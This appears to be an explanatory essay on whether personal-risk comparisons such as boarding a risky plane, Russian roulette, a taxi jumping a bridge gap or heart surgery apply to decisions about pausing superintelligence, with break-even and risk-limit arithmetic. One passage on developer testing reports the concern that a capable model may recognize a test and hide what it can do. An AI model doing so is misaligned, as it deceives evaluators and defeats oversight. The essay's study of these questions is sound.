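# When comparisons with personal risk hold for civilizational decisions about AI

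## The comparisons people make and how to test them

A decision to slow or stop the development of more capable AI would affect everyone alive. People who argue about it often compare it to a much smaller decision, such as whether to board a plane that may crash, play Russian roulette or have dangerous surgery. A personal-risk analogy is an argument from a verdict about a risk to one person or a small group to a verdict about a risk to everyone. The familiar case, whose verdict hardly anyone disputes, is called the source case, and the disputed decision about AI is called the target case.

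The target case usually concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Its critics fear a catastrophe, either human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of control over the future. Many of them want a pause, in which one or more developers deliberately stop or slow their work on more capable AI.

### Four comparisons

Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) made the plane comparison in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, a New York Times essay published that March. They asked readers whether they would board an airplane if half the engineers who built it saw a 10 percent chance of a crash that would kill everyone on it. The numbers came from a 2022 survey of AI researchers. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that 48 percent of 738 respondents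 gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The obvious answer for a passenger is to refuse to board, but Harari, Harris and Raskin recommend something milder. They ask world leaders to "buy time" and want AI to spread no faster than societies can absorb it, which is closer to taking a later flight after an inspection than to giving up flying.

The airplane comparison returned in September 2026, after Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, publicly put the odds of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compared this to Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that there was a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe and no known way to prevent it. In this version, the danger lies in the next generation of aircraft, so the passenger's own flight may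 be safe.

Russian roulette has a similar history. The lawyer and philosopher Tam Hunt and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy used it in *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023), which describes a revolver with "a live round in almost every chamber" and calls for an immediate pause. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, used it at a media roundtable in Geneva in April 2024. According to the ITU (the United Nations agency for telecommunications), he objected to private entities playing the game with the whole human race "for private gain". He used it again in New Delhi in February 2026, and AFP's *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert* quotes him calling it a "total dereliction of duty" for governments to let companies play. He therefore blames governments at least as much as the companies.

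*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) begins with a taxi driver who offers to jump the gap in a bridge that is slowly opening. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. The passengers decline, and Häggström concludes that the head of an AI company has an even stronger duty of restraint than the driver.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom rejects the roulette comparison by name. He proposes instead a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a risky bypass operation. The patient may die during surgery, but will die fairly soon without it. This comparison supports moving quickly towards superintelligence, perhaps with a short pause just before full deployment, and accepting a level of risk that the other three comparisons would rule out.

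### Expected value and break-even risk

Much of the difference between the taxi comparison and the operating table comparison is arithmetic. The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, the mathematician Timothy Gowers writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, a thousandth of the world's population.

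The break-even risk is the probability of disaster at which a gamble's expected gain equals its expected loss. If G is the gain when things go well, L is the loss when they go badly, and p is the probability of disaster, the two balance when (1 − p) × G = p × L, so the break-even risk is G / (G + L). Suppose a taxi passenger with 40 years left to live could save 5 minutes, and a minute saved is worth as much as a minute of life. Then G is 5 minutes, L is about 21 million minutes, and the break-even risk is roughly one in four million. The driver is offering a one in a hundred risk of disaster. Bostrom counts the extra years of life that superintelligence might bring to people now living, and gets a break-even risk of about 97 percent. Nearly all of the difference between the two results comes from G.

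Expected value does not settle every question. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and gives that figure serious weight but does not treat it as decisive. Decision theorists have long disputed whether to multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss.

### How an argument by analogy works

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes the simplest form of an argument by analogy. The source resembles the target in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target has that feature too, or a similar one. Textbooks often advise counting the similarities, which strengthen the argument, and the differences, which weaken it.

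Counting similarities and differences is a poor way to test a comparison. The relation "has the same color as" among swans has the same logical form as "is congruent with" among line segments, but nobody should infer from the way swans flock that congruent lines gather in groups, because the shared form is irrelevant to that conclusion. Differences can mislead too, since some of them strengthen the conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which gives some reason to think that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago than it is today, and so less like Antarctica, but the case for life there at that time is stronger because cold hinders life.

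In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse set conditions for an acceptable argument by analogy, which carries a feature of one case (the source) over to another (the target). She separated the similarities between the two cases from the relations inside each. Within the source, the shared features must be causally linked to the feature being carried over, and the target must not lack any essential feature of the source. For example, physicists once modelled heat on the flow of a fluid. On Hesse's account, the analogy became unacceptable once they found that heat, unlike the fluid, is not conserved. Paul Bartha objected in 2010 that which features count as essential depends on the conclusion one wants to draw. His own account requires the arguer first to state how the shared features are connected to the further feature in the source, and then to check that the target lacks nothing critical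 to that connection.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an example from English law. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a consumer who fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer. The manufacturer could foresee that carelessness would cause harm, and the consumer had no chance to examine the product. Judges later applied the same principle to an engineering firm whose negligent repair made a lift collapse, despite the obvious differences between a lift and a bottle. They refused to apply it when a defective crane injured a workman, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects.

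Under Bartha's approach, a verdict about risk carries over if the features that justify it in the source case are also present in the target, or if they differ in a way that strengthens it. If the passengers are right to refuse the jump because saving five minutes isn't worth risking death, then refusing would be more clearly right if the jump saved only one minute. It might be wrong if a dying child in the back seat needed a hospital.

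These are moral verdicts, so the connection at issue is justification, whereas Hesse's was causal. Trudy Govier, a philosopher of argument, has long distinguished two kinds of analogy on roughly this ground. In *Analogies and Missing Premises* (1989), she calls them inductive and a priori. An inductive analogy uses facts about one thing to predict a fact about another. *Govier's Distinguishing A Priori from Inductive Arguments by Analogy* (Freeman, 2013) explains that in an a priori analogy, the arguer invents a case that shares certain properties with the real one and has a further property that clearly follows from them. Moral intuition can provide that inference, though other considerations may still defeat it.

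The plane is an a priori analogy. It tests whether someone applies a principle consistently, so it works even if nobody has ever boarded such a plane. Someone who would refuse a 10 percent chance of death on a flight, but favors building superintelligence at the same odds, has to point to a relevant difference or give up one of the two verdicts. The story cannot show that the odds are 10 percent. That number comes from a survey, and the story could just as easily have used 1 percent or 50 percent. Similarly, Hunt and Yampolskiy first argue that nobody can control a self-improving AI, and then describe a revolver with almost every chamber loaded to match that conclusion. The revolver gives a reader who doubts the argument about control no further reason to accept it. The word "roulette" can also suggest odds of one in six to a listener who has heard no estimate, because an ordinary revolver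 has six chambers.

### Six features to check

Six features do most of the work in verdicts about risk, and any of them may change between one person's choice and everyone's.

Who chooses matters, because people may accept for themselves a danger that they have no right to impose on a neighbor. The break-even risk, the highest worth accepting, depends on what they stand to gain. The gamble should be compared with what happens if they refuse it. A traveller who doesn't board a plane avoids the risk of a crash, but a heart patient who refuses surgery may still die of the disease. It also matters whether deaths would be independent, as when many people each take a small risk separately, or would happen all together, leaving no survivors to remember or rebuild. Being able to stop or try again makes a risk easier to accept, since people can learn from a first failure, but small risks add up when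 they are repeated.

The last feature is whether the probability is a measured rate, like an airline's crashes per flight, or an opinion, like the 10 percent figure for AI. Shendruk (2026) complains in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that the AI figure merely sounds scientific and lends authority to a wild claim. Axios makes the related but gentler point that "10 percent" can be shorthand inside an AI lab for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

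The four source cases already differ from one another on these features, before anyone compares them with AI.

| | Plane | Russian roulette (Russell's version) | Taxi | Heart surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Each passenger | Companies, for everyone | The driver, who first asks the passengers | The patient |
| What is gained | A trip | Private profit | Five minutes | Years of healthier life |
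| Does refusing remove the risk? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, the disease remains |
| Who dies if it goes wrong | All on board together | Everyone together | All in the car together | One patient |
| Can one stop or try again? | Not after takeoff | Between pulls of the trigger | Not once the car jumps | One can postpone, but not undo |
| Kind of number | Engineers' opinions | Loaded chambers out of the total | Stipulated | A rate from past operations |

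To see how the test works, suppose a driver takes an icy mountain road to a job interview, with a one-in-100,000 chance of a fatal crash. Most people would say she may take that risk. Now suppose a bus company considers the same road for its coaches, at the same risk per trip. At 400 trips a day, 250 days a year, it would make 100,000 trips and should expect about one fatal crash a year. If the trips are independent, the chance of at least one is about 63 percent. A single crash could kill fifty people, who may not know that a safer road exists. The risk being acceptable for the driver doesn't make it acceptable for the company, because the company is choosing for others and repeating the gamble. The company does have two advantages over her, since it can close the route after a near miss and will soon have real accident figures instead of a guess.

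A conclusion that one person should not take a risk is easier to extend to a larger group. If the driver should stay off the road because her brakes are failing, a company whose coaches have failing brakes should keep them off it too, and the extra passengers strengthen the case. The conclusion can still reverse if staying put is also dangerous. When a wildfire is closing in on a town and the icy road is the only way out, keeping the coaches parked no longer keeps anyone safe, and the company should probably send them.

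### Who is deciding

Harari and colleagues put the question "Would you still board?" to a passenger who can walk away, but they direct their advice to world leaders and say that companies are racing to put all of humanity on the plane. The person answering the question is not one of the people who must act on the answer. A comparison that holds for one decision-maker may fail for another, so at least three should be considered separately: a single developer, a government, and all states acting together.

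A single developer that stops while its rivals carry on removes little of the danger, like a pilot who resigns but stays on board while a colleague takes the controls. Russell told AFP that he believes each of the main companies' chief executives wants to "disarm" but cannot do so alone, because investors would fire them. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*, adds that competitors would quickly take their place. Bostrom thinks the leading developer does have one useful option, to use its lead for extra precautions, but such a pause ends when a rival catches up, and he puts current leads at a few months. The plane comparison is therefore a weak guide to what one company's refusal would achieve. It may still bear on what the company is entitled to do, since a rival's willingness to endanger strangers is a poor excuse for endangering them too.

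A government can bind every company on its territory, so its refusal removes more of the risk than a company's would, though foreign projects can continue. It also has a better claim than a company to choose for its citizens, but no similar claim to choose for people elsewhere. Bostrom warns that a state moratorium could outlast its purpose or shift the work to the military.

Only all states acting together come close to the position of the traveller at the gate, who is safe if he refuses. Even they would have to detect secret projects, and Bostrom adds that a tightly enforced worldwide ban might become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere. Even if every state kept to a treaty, people would still be more like the heart patient than a healthy traveller, because they would go on dying of the diseases that Bostrom hopes superintelligence will cure.

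## The view that the plane and roulette comparisons hold

Defenders of the plane and roulette comparisons usually admit that building superintelligence differs from boarding a plane in many ways, but they argue that most of the differences strengthen the case for refusing. Häggström, a mathematical statistician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, makes this argument with his example of a taxi at an opening bridge. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) argues that benefits could justify a risk of extinction only if the risk were negligible. Stuart Russell, who favors the roulette comparison, has suggested how small the risk would need to be.

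### Häggström's taxi argument

The taxi argument is about the decision by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, to release the company's new model, GPT-5, in August 2025. Häggström compares Altman with the driver who offers to jump the gap, and reasons as follows.

1. The passengers should refuse, because a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car is far too high a price for five minutes.
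2. Releasing the model resembles the jump. The purpose is harmless in both cases, and the worst outcome is many orders of magnitude worse than the intended one is good.
3. The cases differ in three ways. The driver knows the odds and Altman doesn't. The AI could do far more good than a quick crossing, and far more harm than a crash. The driver asks his passengers, while Altman has asked hardly anyone.
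4. All of these differences call for more restraint, so Altman's duty to hold back is even stronger than the driver's.

The difference over permission is the easiest to accept. A driver who jumped the gap without asking would behave worse than one who asked first, even if both landed safely. Häggström asks for democratic approval rather than a veto for everyone on Earth, which would stop almost any large project. But permission mostly settles who may decide, and an elected government with permission would still need to know how much risk to accept.

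Not knowing the odds is a less certain reason for restraint. Suppose the driver thinks the chance of a crash could be one in a million, one in a hundred or one in two, each equally likely. The average is 17 percent, and nearly all of it comes from the worst possibility. Passengers who took one in a hundred as their best guess and ignored the spread would badly underestimate the danger. But if 1 percent is already the average of everything the driver thinks possible, a single jump has the same expected value as one at a known 1 percent. The uncertainty would then matter mainly because the driver could stop the car and look at the gap.

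It is hard to check how dangerous an AI model is. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities before release, but Häggström describes several problems with this. No finite number of tests covers every situation in which a model will be used. A clever enough model may also recognize a test and hide what it can do, so testers would have to trust the model before they could trust the result. And the model is already running inside the company during testing. A developer therefore cannot easily replace an unknown probability with a small known one, though this doesn't show that the risk is high.

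The claim about larger stakes is the weakest part of the argument. The break-even risk depends on the ratio of gain to loss, so multiplying both by the same number leaves it unchanged. Going from four people in a taxi to eight billion on Earth multiplies the loss by two billion. The gain grows by the same factor if AI gives each person the equivalent of five minutes. If AI gives them more, the break-even risk rises, and the difference in stakes becomes a reason to accept *more* risk than the taxi passengers would.

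The break-even risk depends on what the AI does. Assume again that people have an average of 40 years left. If AI gave each of them a benefit worth one day of life, the break-even risk would be about 1 in 15,000. A benefit worth a month would raise it to about 1 in 480, and one worth roughly five months would raise it to the 1 percent risk that the driver offered. A slightly better chatbot is surely worth less than five months of life to the average person, but a superintelligence that cured the main causes of death might be worth much more. The taxi verdict therefore applies quite easily to the release of GPT-5, but applying it to superintelligence requires a further argument.

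*A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also suggests that large benefits could easily make a risk of a few percent a rational gamble for humanity. The essay describes this result as surprising and its numbers as very speculative.

Häggström could repair the argument by looking at what hurrying gains. If the taxi passengers refuse, they will still cross the bridge, just five minutes later. If a safer AI could arrive some years later, hurrying gains only what people would lose during the wait, which is less than everything AI could ever give them. How much less depends on how many people would die while waiting.

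The loss could also be larger than the deaths of people now alive, since extinction would prevent all later generations. Häggström cites Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate of 10^16 potential future people on this planet, over a million times the present population. Counting them would increase the loss much more than the gain, unless superintelligence also improved their lives. But Häggström has come to see this as "an impractical detour" when AI may kill people who are alive today, so he doesn't rely on it.

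In 2026 Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, called the case for rushing towards superintelligence "abhorrent" in present circumstances, and discussed Bostrom's paper as an example. A newsletter reader more sympathetic to Bostrom thought that a 99 percent chance of good thousand-year lives for present and future generations was well worth a 1 percent risk of extinction. Häggström answered that ordinary people would reject this kind of calculation, and that someone should at least ask their permission. He added that it took wishful thinking to put the risk as low as 1 percent, or even 20. In that exchange, he defended restraint by appealing to permission and the size of the risk, and didn't need the claim that larger benefits call for more caution.

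### Limits on acceptable risk

Another way to defend the comparisons is to check estimates of the danger from AI against a numerical limit, the highest risk that people would tolerate from a dangerous activity.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that developers go slowly until the risk of extinction is negligible, for example under 0.001 percent per century. They reject the comparison with a new drug, whose benefits doctors weigh against its side effects, because those side effects are local, while extinction would be global and permanent.

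Russell gave a stricter limit on December 2, 2025, in pre-trial testimony for *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying a promise to remain a nonprofit. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes him as saying the risk should be no worse than the background risk from asteroids and similar dangers. He thought people would accept something "closer to 1 in 100 million per year". OpenAI wanted to block his testimony as "dystopian", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a doomer in court*. SecurityWeek reports that the judge warned the lawyers at the trial not to get "sidetracked" by AI's dangers, though Russell testified there that the race to build AI threatens humanity.

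In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), Huw Price, an emeritus professor of philosophy at Cambridge, uses the accident rate of commercial flights as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that could end the species. He assumes about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per ten million flights.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson might accept far more. In February 2023, while working on safety at OpenAI, he coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of existential catastrophe that a person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. In *Should GPT exist?*, he confessed that his own might be as high as 2 percent.

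Some readers mistook the 2 percent for an estimate of the danger. Aaronson corrected them in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, but then gave about a 2 percent chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central role in human extinction. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central role in saving humanity. Häggström describes the Faust parameter differently, as the level of risk below which Aaronson would not halt AI development. That changes the bargain, because people would then accept the risk in return for everything AI might do for them, including protection from other disasters.

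| Who proposes it | Highest acceptable risk | Counted per | Of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Under 0.001 percent (1 in 100,000) | Century | Existential catastrophe |
| Russell, quoted by PC Gamer | About 1 in 100 million | Year | Human extinction |
| Price | At most about 1 in 10 million | Flight | A serious air accident, as a guide for AI |
| Aaronson | Perhaps 2 percent | Single bargain | Existential catastrophe |

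Safety regulators use still other units. The figure usually quoted for airliner design is one catastrophic failure of any given type per billion flight hours. Britain's Health and Safety Executive is best known for its ceilings on a person's yearly risk of death from an industrial hazard, usually quoted as 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public.

The airliner limit of one in a billion is ten times smaller than Russell's 1 in 100 million, but it is the looser limit because it applies per flight hour and his applies per year. A year has 8,760 hours, so a machine that ran all year at the airliner limit would have about a 1 in 114,000 chance of disaster, nearly 900 times the risk Russell would allow.

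A limit per century can be converted to a yearly limit by dividing by 100. Hendrycks and colleagues' figure works out at about 1 in 10 million per year, ten times looser than Russell's. Converting a limit per flight or per release requires an estimate of how many there will be each year. If companies made 20 dangerous releases a year and each one just met Price's limit, the yearly risk would be about 1 in 500,000. Aaronson's 2 percent applies once, and Häggström warns against allowing it again for each new model. At Russell's limit, the risk would take two million years to add up to 2 percent.

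The British ceilings can't be converted into a limit on extinction risk, because they limit an individual's risk of death. A mine could kill one worker in a thousand every year without endangering people elsewhere, let alone the species. The ceilings do show that regulators have demanded more safety for bystanders than for workers, who have at least chosen the job.

Confusion over units doesn't undermine Russell's argument, because the gap between his limit and current estimates is much larger than any error it could cause. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent within a decade is about 1 percent a year, a million times Russell's limit. Axios reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, puts the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 percent, and that Musk has put it as high as 20 percent. Even if Hubinger's estimate were a thousand times too high, the risk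 would still be a thousand times over the limit. So Russell can rely on the gap even though he admits, in the same testimony, that he doesn't know where the widely quoted estimates come from.

The limit is easier to dispute. People put up with the risk from asteroids largely because they have had no choice, and they get nothing in return for it. A new risk of that size would add little to the dangers humanity already faces, so it seems fair to call it negligible. But a larger risk could still be acceptable, since people often accept danger in return for something they want. Aaronson's question is at least about such an exchange. Even so, his limit is less than a fifth of Hubinger's estimate, so anyone who accepted both would also have to refuse.

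### The Trinity test

People have made at least one real decision that they suspected might kill everyone. In July 1945 the United States exploded the first atomic bomb in New Mexico, in a test code-named Trinity. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, had worried that the explosion might start a chain reaction in the atmosphere and end life on Earth.

Most of them thought this very unlikely, but because the stakes were so high, the physicists Konopinski, Marvin and Teller took a closer look and found ignition improbable. Häggström points out that they ended their report less reassuringly, by calling further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. But the report is dated 1946, so nobody could have read its final wording before the test. There is other evidence that doubts remained. Hendrycks and colleagues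 write that Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the project's laboratory, thought the frightening calculations were probably wrong but remained deeply concerned, and that the team debated them until the day of the explosion.

Writers also often mention that Arthur Compton, another of the project's leading physicists, supposedly would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been above about three in a million. The figure comes from an interview published in 1959, so it is weak evidence of what anyone decided at the time. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that limit would have allowed roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

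The atmosphere didn't catch fire, and physicists now know that it couldn't have. Häggström argues that the people in charge did not know this when they went ahead. The outcome can't show that they chose well, because if the atmosphere had ignited, nobody would have survived to judge the decision a mistake.

Häggström sees the same pattern in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. The report concluded that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, but added that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". OpenAI released the model anyway. Many scientific reports end with a call for more research, so the similar wording is not evidence that the risks were similar in size.

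The more important difference is that the Manhattan Project's physicists had a definite question about nuclear reactions in air and a theory they could use to calculate the answer. AI developers have no comparable theory of what a more capable model will do. Hendrycks and colleagues draw this contrast between AI and nuclear reactors, which still have accidents although engineers understand the principles behind them. If the physicists were right to investigate a danger that was very unlikely according to their theory, AI developers have at least as much reason to investigate the dangers of their models.

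### Why a low probability can be enough

Price argues more generally that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. He wanted a slogan as easy to remember as "correlation is not causation", and proposed "big bang, low bar".

The principle follows from expected value. Suppose a precaution involves a certain loss C and would prevent a loss L that otherwise has probability p. The precaution is worth taking when p × L is greater than C, or when p is greater than C / L. If L is a thousand times larger, a probability a thousand times smaller justifies the same precaution.

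The same reasoning explains why different institutions require different amounts of proof. Price takes two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency room doctors investigate many chest pains that turn out to be harmless, because missing a heart attack could kill the patient. Criminal courts demand strong proof of guilt, because convicting an innocent person is a serious mistake. Price thinks that setting aside the risk of extinction from AI should likewise require much stronger proof than investigating it.

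Price was responding to a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*, in which the editors told people to stop talking about a future "AI doomsday" when AI already causes harm. He argues that the editors could not have been certain enough to dismiss the danger. He doesn't claim that it is real, and he accepts that there are major figures on both sides.

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. On the day before its launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which had supplied the seals on the shuttle's booster rockets, warned that freezing weather could make them fail. The company's engineers had foreseen the problem six months earlier. A NASA manager asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers, and the shuttle exploded after takeoff, killing all seven crew members. NASA's management had officially aimed for a 1 in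 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the disaster, found that NASA's engineers put the risk closer to 1 in 100. A strict risk limit gives little protection if the people in charge don't believe warnings that it has been passed.

Hendrycks and colleagues quote the writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb's remark that people can refuse to play Russian roulette without evidence that the gun is loaded. They conclude that AI companies should have to give positive evidence of safety before they train a new system.

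These examples are persuasive partly because caution required so little sacrifice. NASA could have waited for warmer weather, and a person who declines a game of roulette loses nothing worth having. Price's low threshold is mainly for deciding whether to take a risk seriously, which could mean paying for research or creating an institution to assess the warnings. These measures are minor compared with the possible loss, so even a very small probability of that loss justifies them. A long pause would require a much greater sacrifice, so it would need a correspondingly higher probability to justify it.

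Precautions can also do harm, so a low bar for taking them against one danger can lead to another. Aaronson gives the example of campaigners who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s, sure that they were preventing a disaster. He argues that they made nuclear power so expensive that countries burned more fossil fuel instead, which helped to cause climate change.

Hendrycks and colleagues have an answer for those who care mainly about the very long run. Some supporters of fast development complain that humanity loses a galaxy it might have settled with each year of delay. But extinction would mean losing all of them. With a billion galaxies within reach, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than one in a billion. This argument is much weaker for someone who cares mainly about people alive today, some of whom would die during that year.

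### Risks too small to count

A possible objection is that if a low probability is enough, the principle forbids everything, because any action could conceivably set off a global disaster, and a large enough disaster would outweigh any benefit. Philosophers call a version of this problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary unarmed mugger who gets a wallet by promising an enormous reward that he almost certainly won't deliver. Price accepts that the principle needs some protection against such claims, and would rely on experts to filter them out. He doesn't think the objection applies to AI at present, because the probabilities that experts give are far from tiny.

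Häggström answers with another version of the taxi story. If the driver proposed a maneuver with a 10^-30 chance of a fatal crash, he wouldn't object, because that is far less dangerous than crossing a street. Crossing a street may even be more likely than that to start a global catastrophe, since wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start the First World War. If GPT-5 had only a 10^-30 chance of ending civilization, Häggström would think the risk hardly worth noticing.

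The highest acceptable risk must therefore be above 10^-30. Calculating expected value gives little help in finding it if the calculation includes every person who might ever live. Under some of Bostrom's larger estimates of the future population, even a 10^-30 risk would mean trillions of expected deaths, which would rule out even crossing a street. Häggström declines to name his own limit, but says it is far above 10^-30 and far below the current risk from AI, which he believes is well into double-digit percentages.

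This is a good answer to the objection, because people can know that something is on the wrong side of a line without knowing exactly where the line is. Most people couldn't say how much whisky makes a driver unsafe, but they would take the keys from someone who had drunk a bottle. The answer is less useful to someone who thinks the risk from AI is 1 in 1,000. That risk is well within Aaronson's limit but far above the one Hendrycks and colleagues propose, and Häggström gives no way to choose between the two limits.

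Even if people agreed on a limit, someone would still have to show that an AI system met it. Häggström and Hendrycks et al. both assign that task to developers, but testing alone would not be enough. To be 95 percent confident that the chance of disaster in a given trial is below 1 in 100 million, one needs about 300 million trials without a disaster. Airlines can gather evidence on roughly that scale because they make tens of millions of flights a year, but developers cannot release 300 million superintelligences to see how many cause a disaster.

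A developer would need a theoretical argument that the system was safe. Russell has been working towards one for years, and Bove notes that the research center Russell founded at Berkeley in 2016 advocates "provably beneficial" AI. Until someone finds such an argument, a limit of 1 in 100 million per year would in practice ban building superintelligence.

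## The view that building superintelligence is like risky surgery

A limit as strict as Russell's would delay superintelligence for a long time, perhaps forever. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tries to work out what people alive now would lose from such a delay. Bostrom released it in February 2026, and it surprised readers who knew him for more than twenty years of work on preventing human extinction. Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the biggest influences on his thinking about AI, called it "a bit of a shock".

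### Why a patient and not a gambler

Bostrom starts with the deaths that AI does not cause. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, aging and other causes, and most people now alive will die within a few decades. He answers the slogan that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence by saying that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He expects that a superintelligence under human control could cure diseases and restore old people to youthful health. It might also help prevent wars and counter new biological weapons.

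He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because a player who puts down the revolver is safe, while a heart patient who declines surgery is still in danger. She might live for several more months, but her risk of a fatal heart attack, though small on any one day, accumulates. She may still have a reason to wait if a more skillful surgeon will soon be available. In the AI case, the better surgeon corresponds to progress in safety research.

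The proportions in the surgery story are close to Bostrom's. If the patient has 5 months left without surgery and 15 years with it, successful surgery multiplies her remaining life by 36, and Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would multiply the average person's by 35. The urgency doesn't match as well. A patient with 5 months to live who puts off surgery for a year will probably die before having it, while the average person who waits a year for superintelligence will almost certainly survive the wait. So the comparison is a better guide to whether to accept a large risk than to how soon to accept it.

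### Launching now or never

Bostrom's first model has only two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never launching it. He assumes that without superintelligence, people have 40 years left on average, roughly the world's life expectancy at birth (73) minus its median age (a little over 30). He supposes that after a successful launch, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that constant risk, people would live about 1,400 years on average (1 / 0.0007).

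Let P be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching gives an average of (1 − P) × 1,400 years, and never launching gives 40. Launching is therefore better when

(1 − P) × 1,400 > 40, or P < 1 − 40/1,400, which is about 97 percent.

At a risk of 97 percent, the average person could expect 42 more years, slightly more than without superintelligence. At 98 percent, they could expect 28.

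The limit depends heavily on how much life superintelligence would add. If success raised average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the limit would drop to 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent. That is still well above most of the risk estimates that worry people. To offset a 10 percent risk, superintelligence would need to add only about four and a half years to average remaining life. So a reader who finds 1,400 years absurd can still take the argument seriously.

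The general formula uses hazard rates. A hazard rate is the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that it has not yet happened, and here the disaster is a person's death. If m0 is the yearly rate before launch, m1 is the rate after a successful launch, and q0 and q1 measure the quality of life before and after, then launching is better when

P < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0).

If life after launch were twice as good as life now, the limit would rise from 97.1 to 98.6 percent in the 1,400-year case, and from 33 to 67 percent in the 60-year case.

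Bostrom's P covers human extinction but not permanent loss of control. He points out that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with human interests, might not kill everyone. On his assumptions, the acceptable probability of misalignment could therefore be as high as 100 percent. This is because he measures success in years of life, so people who lived for centuries under an AI they could never overrule would count as beneficiaries, provided their lives were reasonably good.

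### How long to wait

Few people want to give up superintelligence forever. Bostrom notes that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, seem to favor building it after a very long delay. His second model therefore concerns when to build it. In it, safety research lowers P at a rate r, so P falls by rP per year.

Suppose that everyone waits a little longer. The launch becomes safer, and each bit of risk removed is worth a life of 1/m1 years. People also live through the extra time. But some of them die while waiting, at the rate m0, and each of those loses a chance of 1 − P at a life of 1/m1 years. Waiting pays as long as

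rP × (1/m1) + 1 > m0 × (1 − P) × (1/m1).

Multiplying both sides by m1 gives a simpler rule: wait while

rP + m1 > m0(1 − P).

If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls steadily by 10 percent of its current value each year, r is about 0.105. With m0 at 1/40 and m1 at 1/1,400, each year of delay at first gains about 74 expected years of life per person, plus the year itself, and loses about 17.5, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. As the risk falls, each further year of delay removes less of it, and people who die before the launch miss more. The gains and losses balance when P reaches (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r), which is about 19 percent. The risk takes 9.4 years to fall that far, and waiting until then raises the average person's life expectancy from 700 years to about 910.

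If the risk starts at 20 percent, it is already close to the balance point, and the best wait is only eight months. If it starts at 10 percent, the best choice under the rule is to launch at once.

In Bostrom's model, the best delay before launching superintelligence is longest when safety progress is neither very slow nor very fast. If the risk of extinction starts at 50 percent, the best delay is 3.9 years when the risk falls by half each year, but 1.7 years when it falls by 90 percent a year, because the safety work is soon done. When the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, launching immediately is best, because waiting would reduce the risk so little. With no safety progress at all, launching immediately is best in the model even if the risk is 95 percent.

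These short waits depend on a simplification about when people die. Bostrom sets the yearly death rate, m0, at 1/40 so that the average person has 40 years left. Among eight billion people, that rate means about 550,000 deaths a day, over three times the 170,000 he reports. Real death rates are low for most of life and climb steeply in old age, so a constant rate puts too many deaths in the first few years. This doesn't affect the 97 percent limit, which depends only on total years of life, but it exaggerates the harm of a short pause. With today's death rate of about 0.8 percent a year, rising somewhat as the present population ages, a starting risk of 20 percent would justify waiting about ten years instead of eight months, and the risk at launch would then be about 7 percent.

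### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

Bostrom checks his results by adding assumptions. The table gives the best delay for two starting risks at each of two rates of safety progress. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

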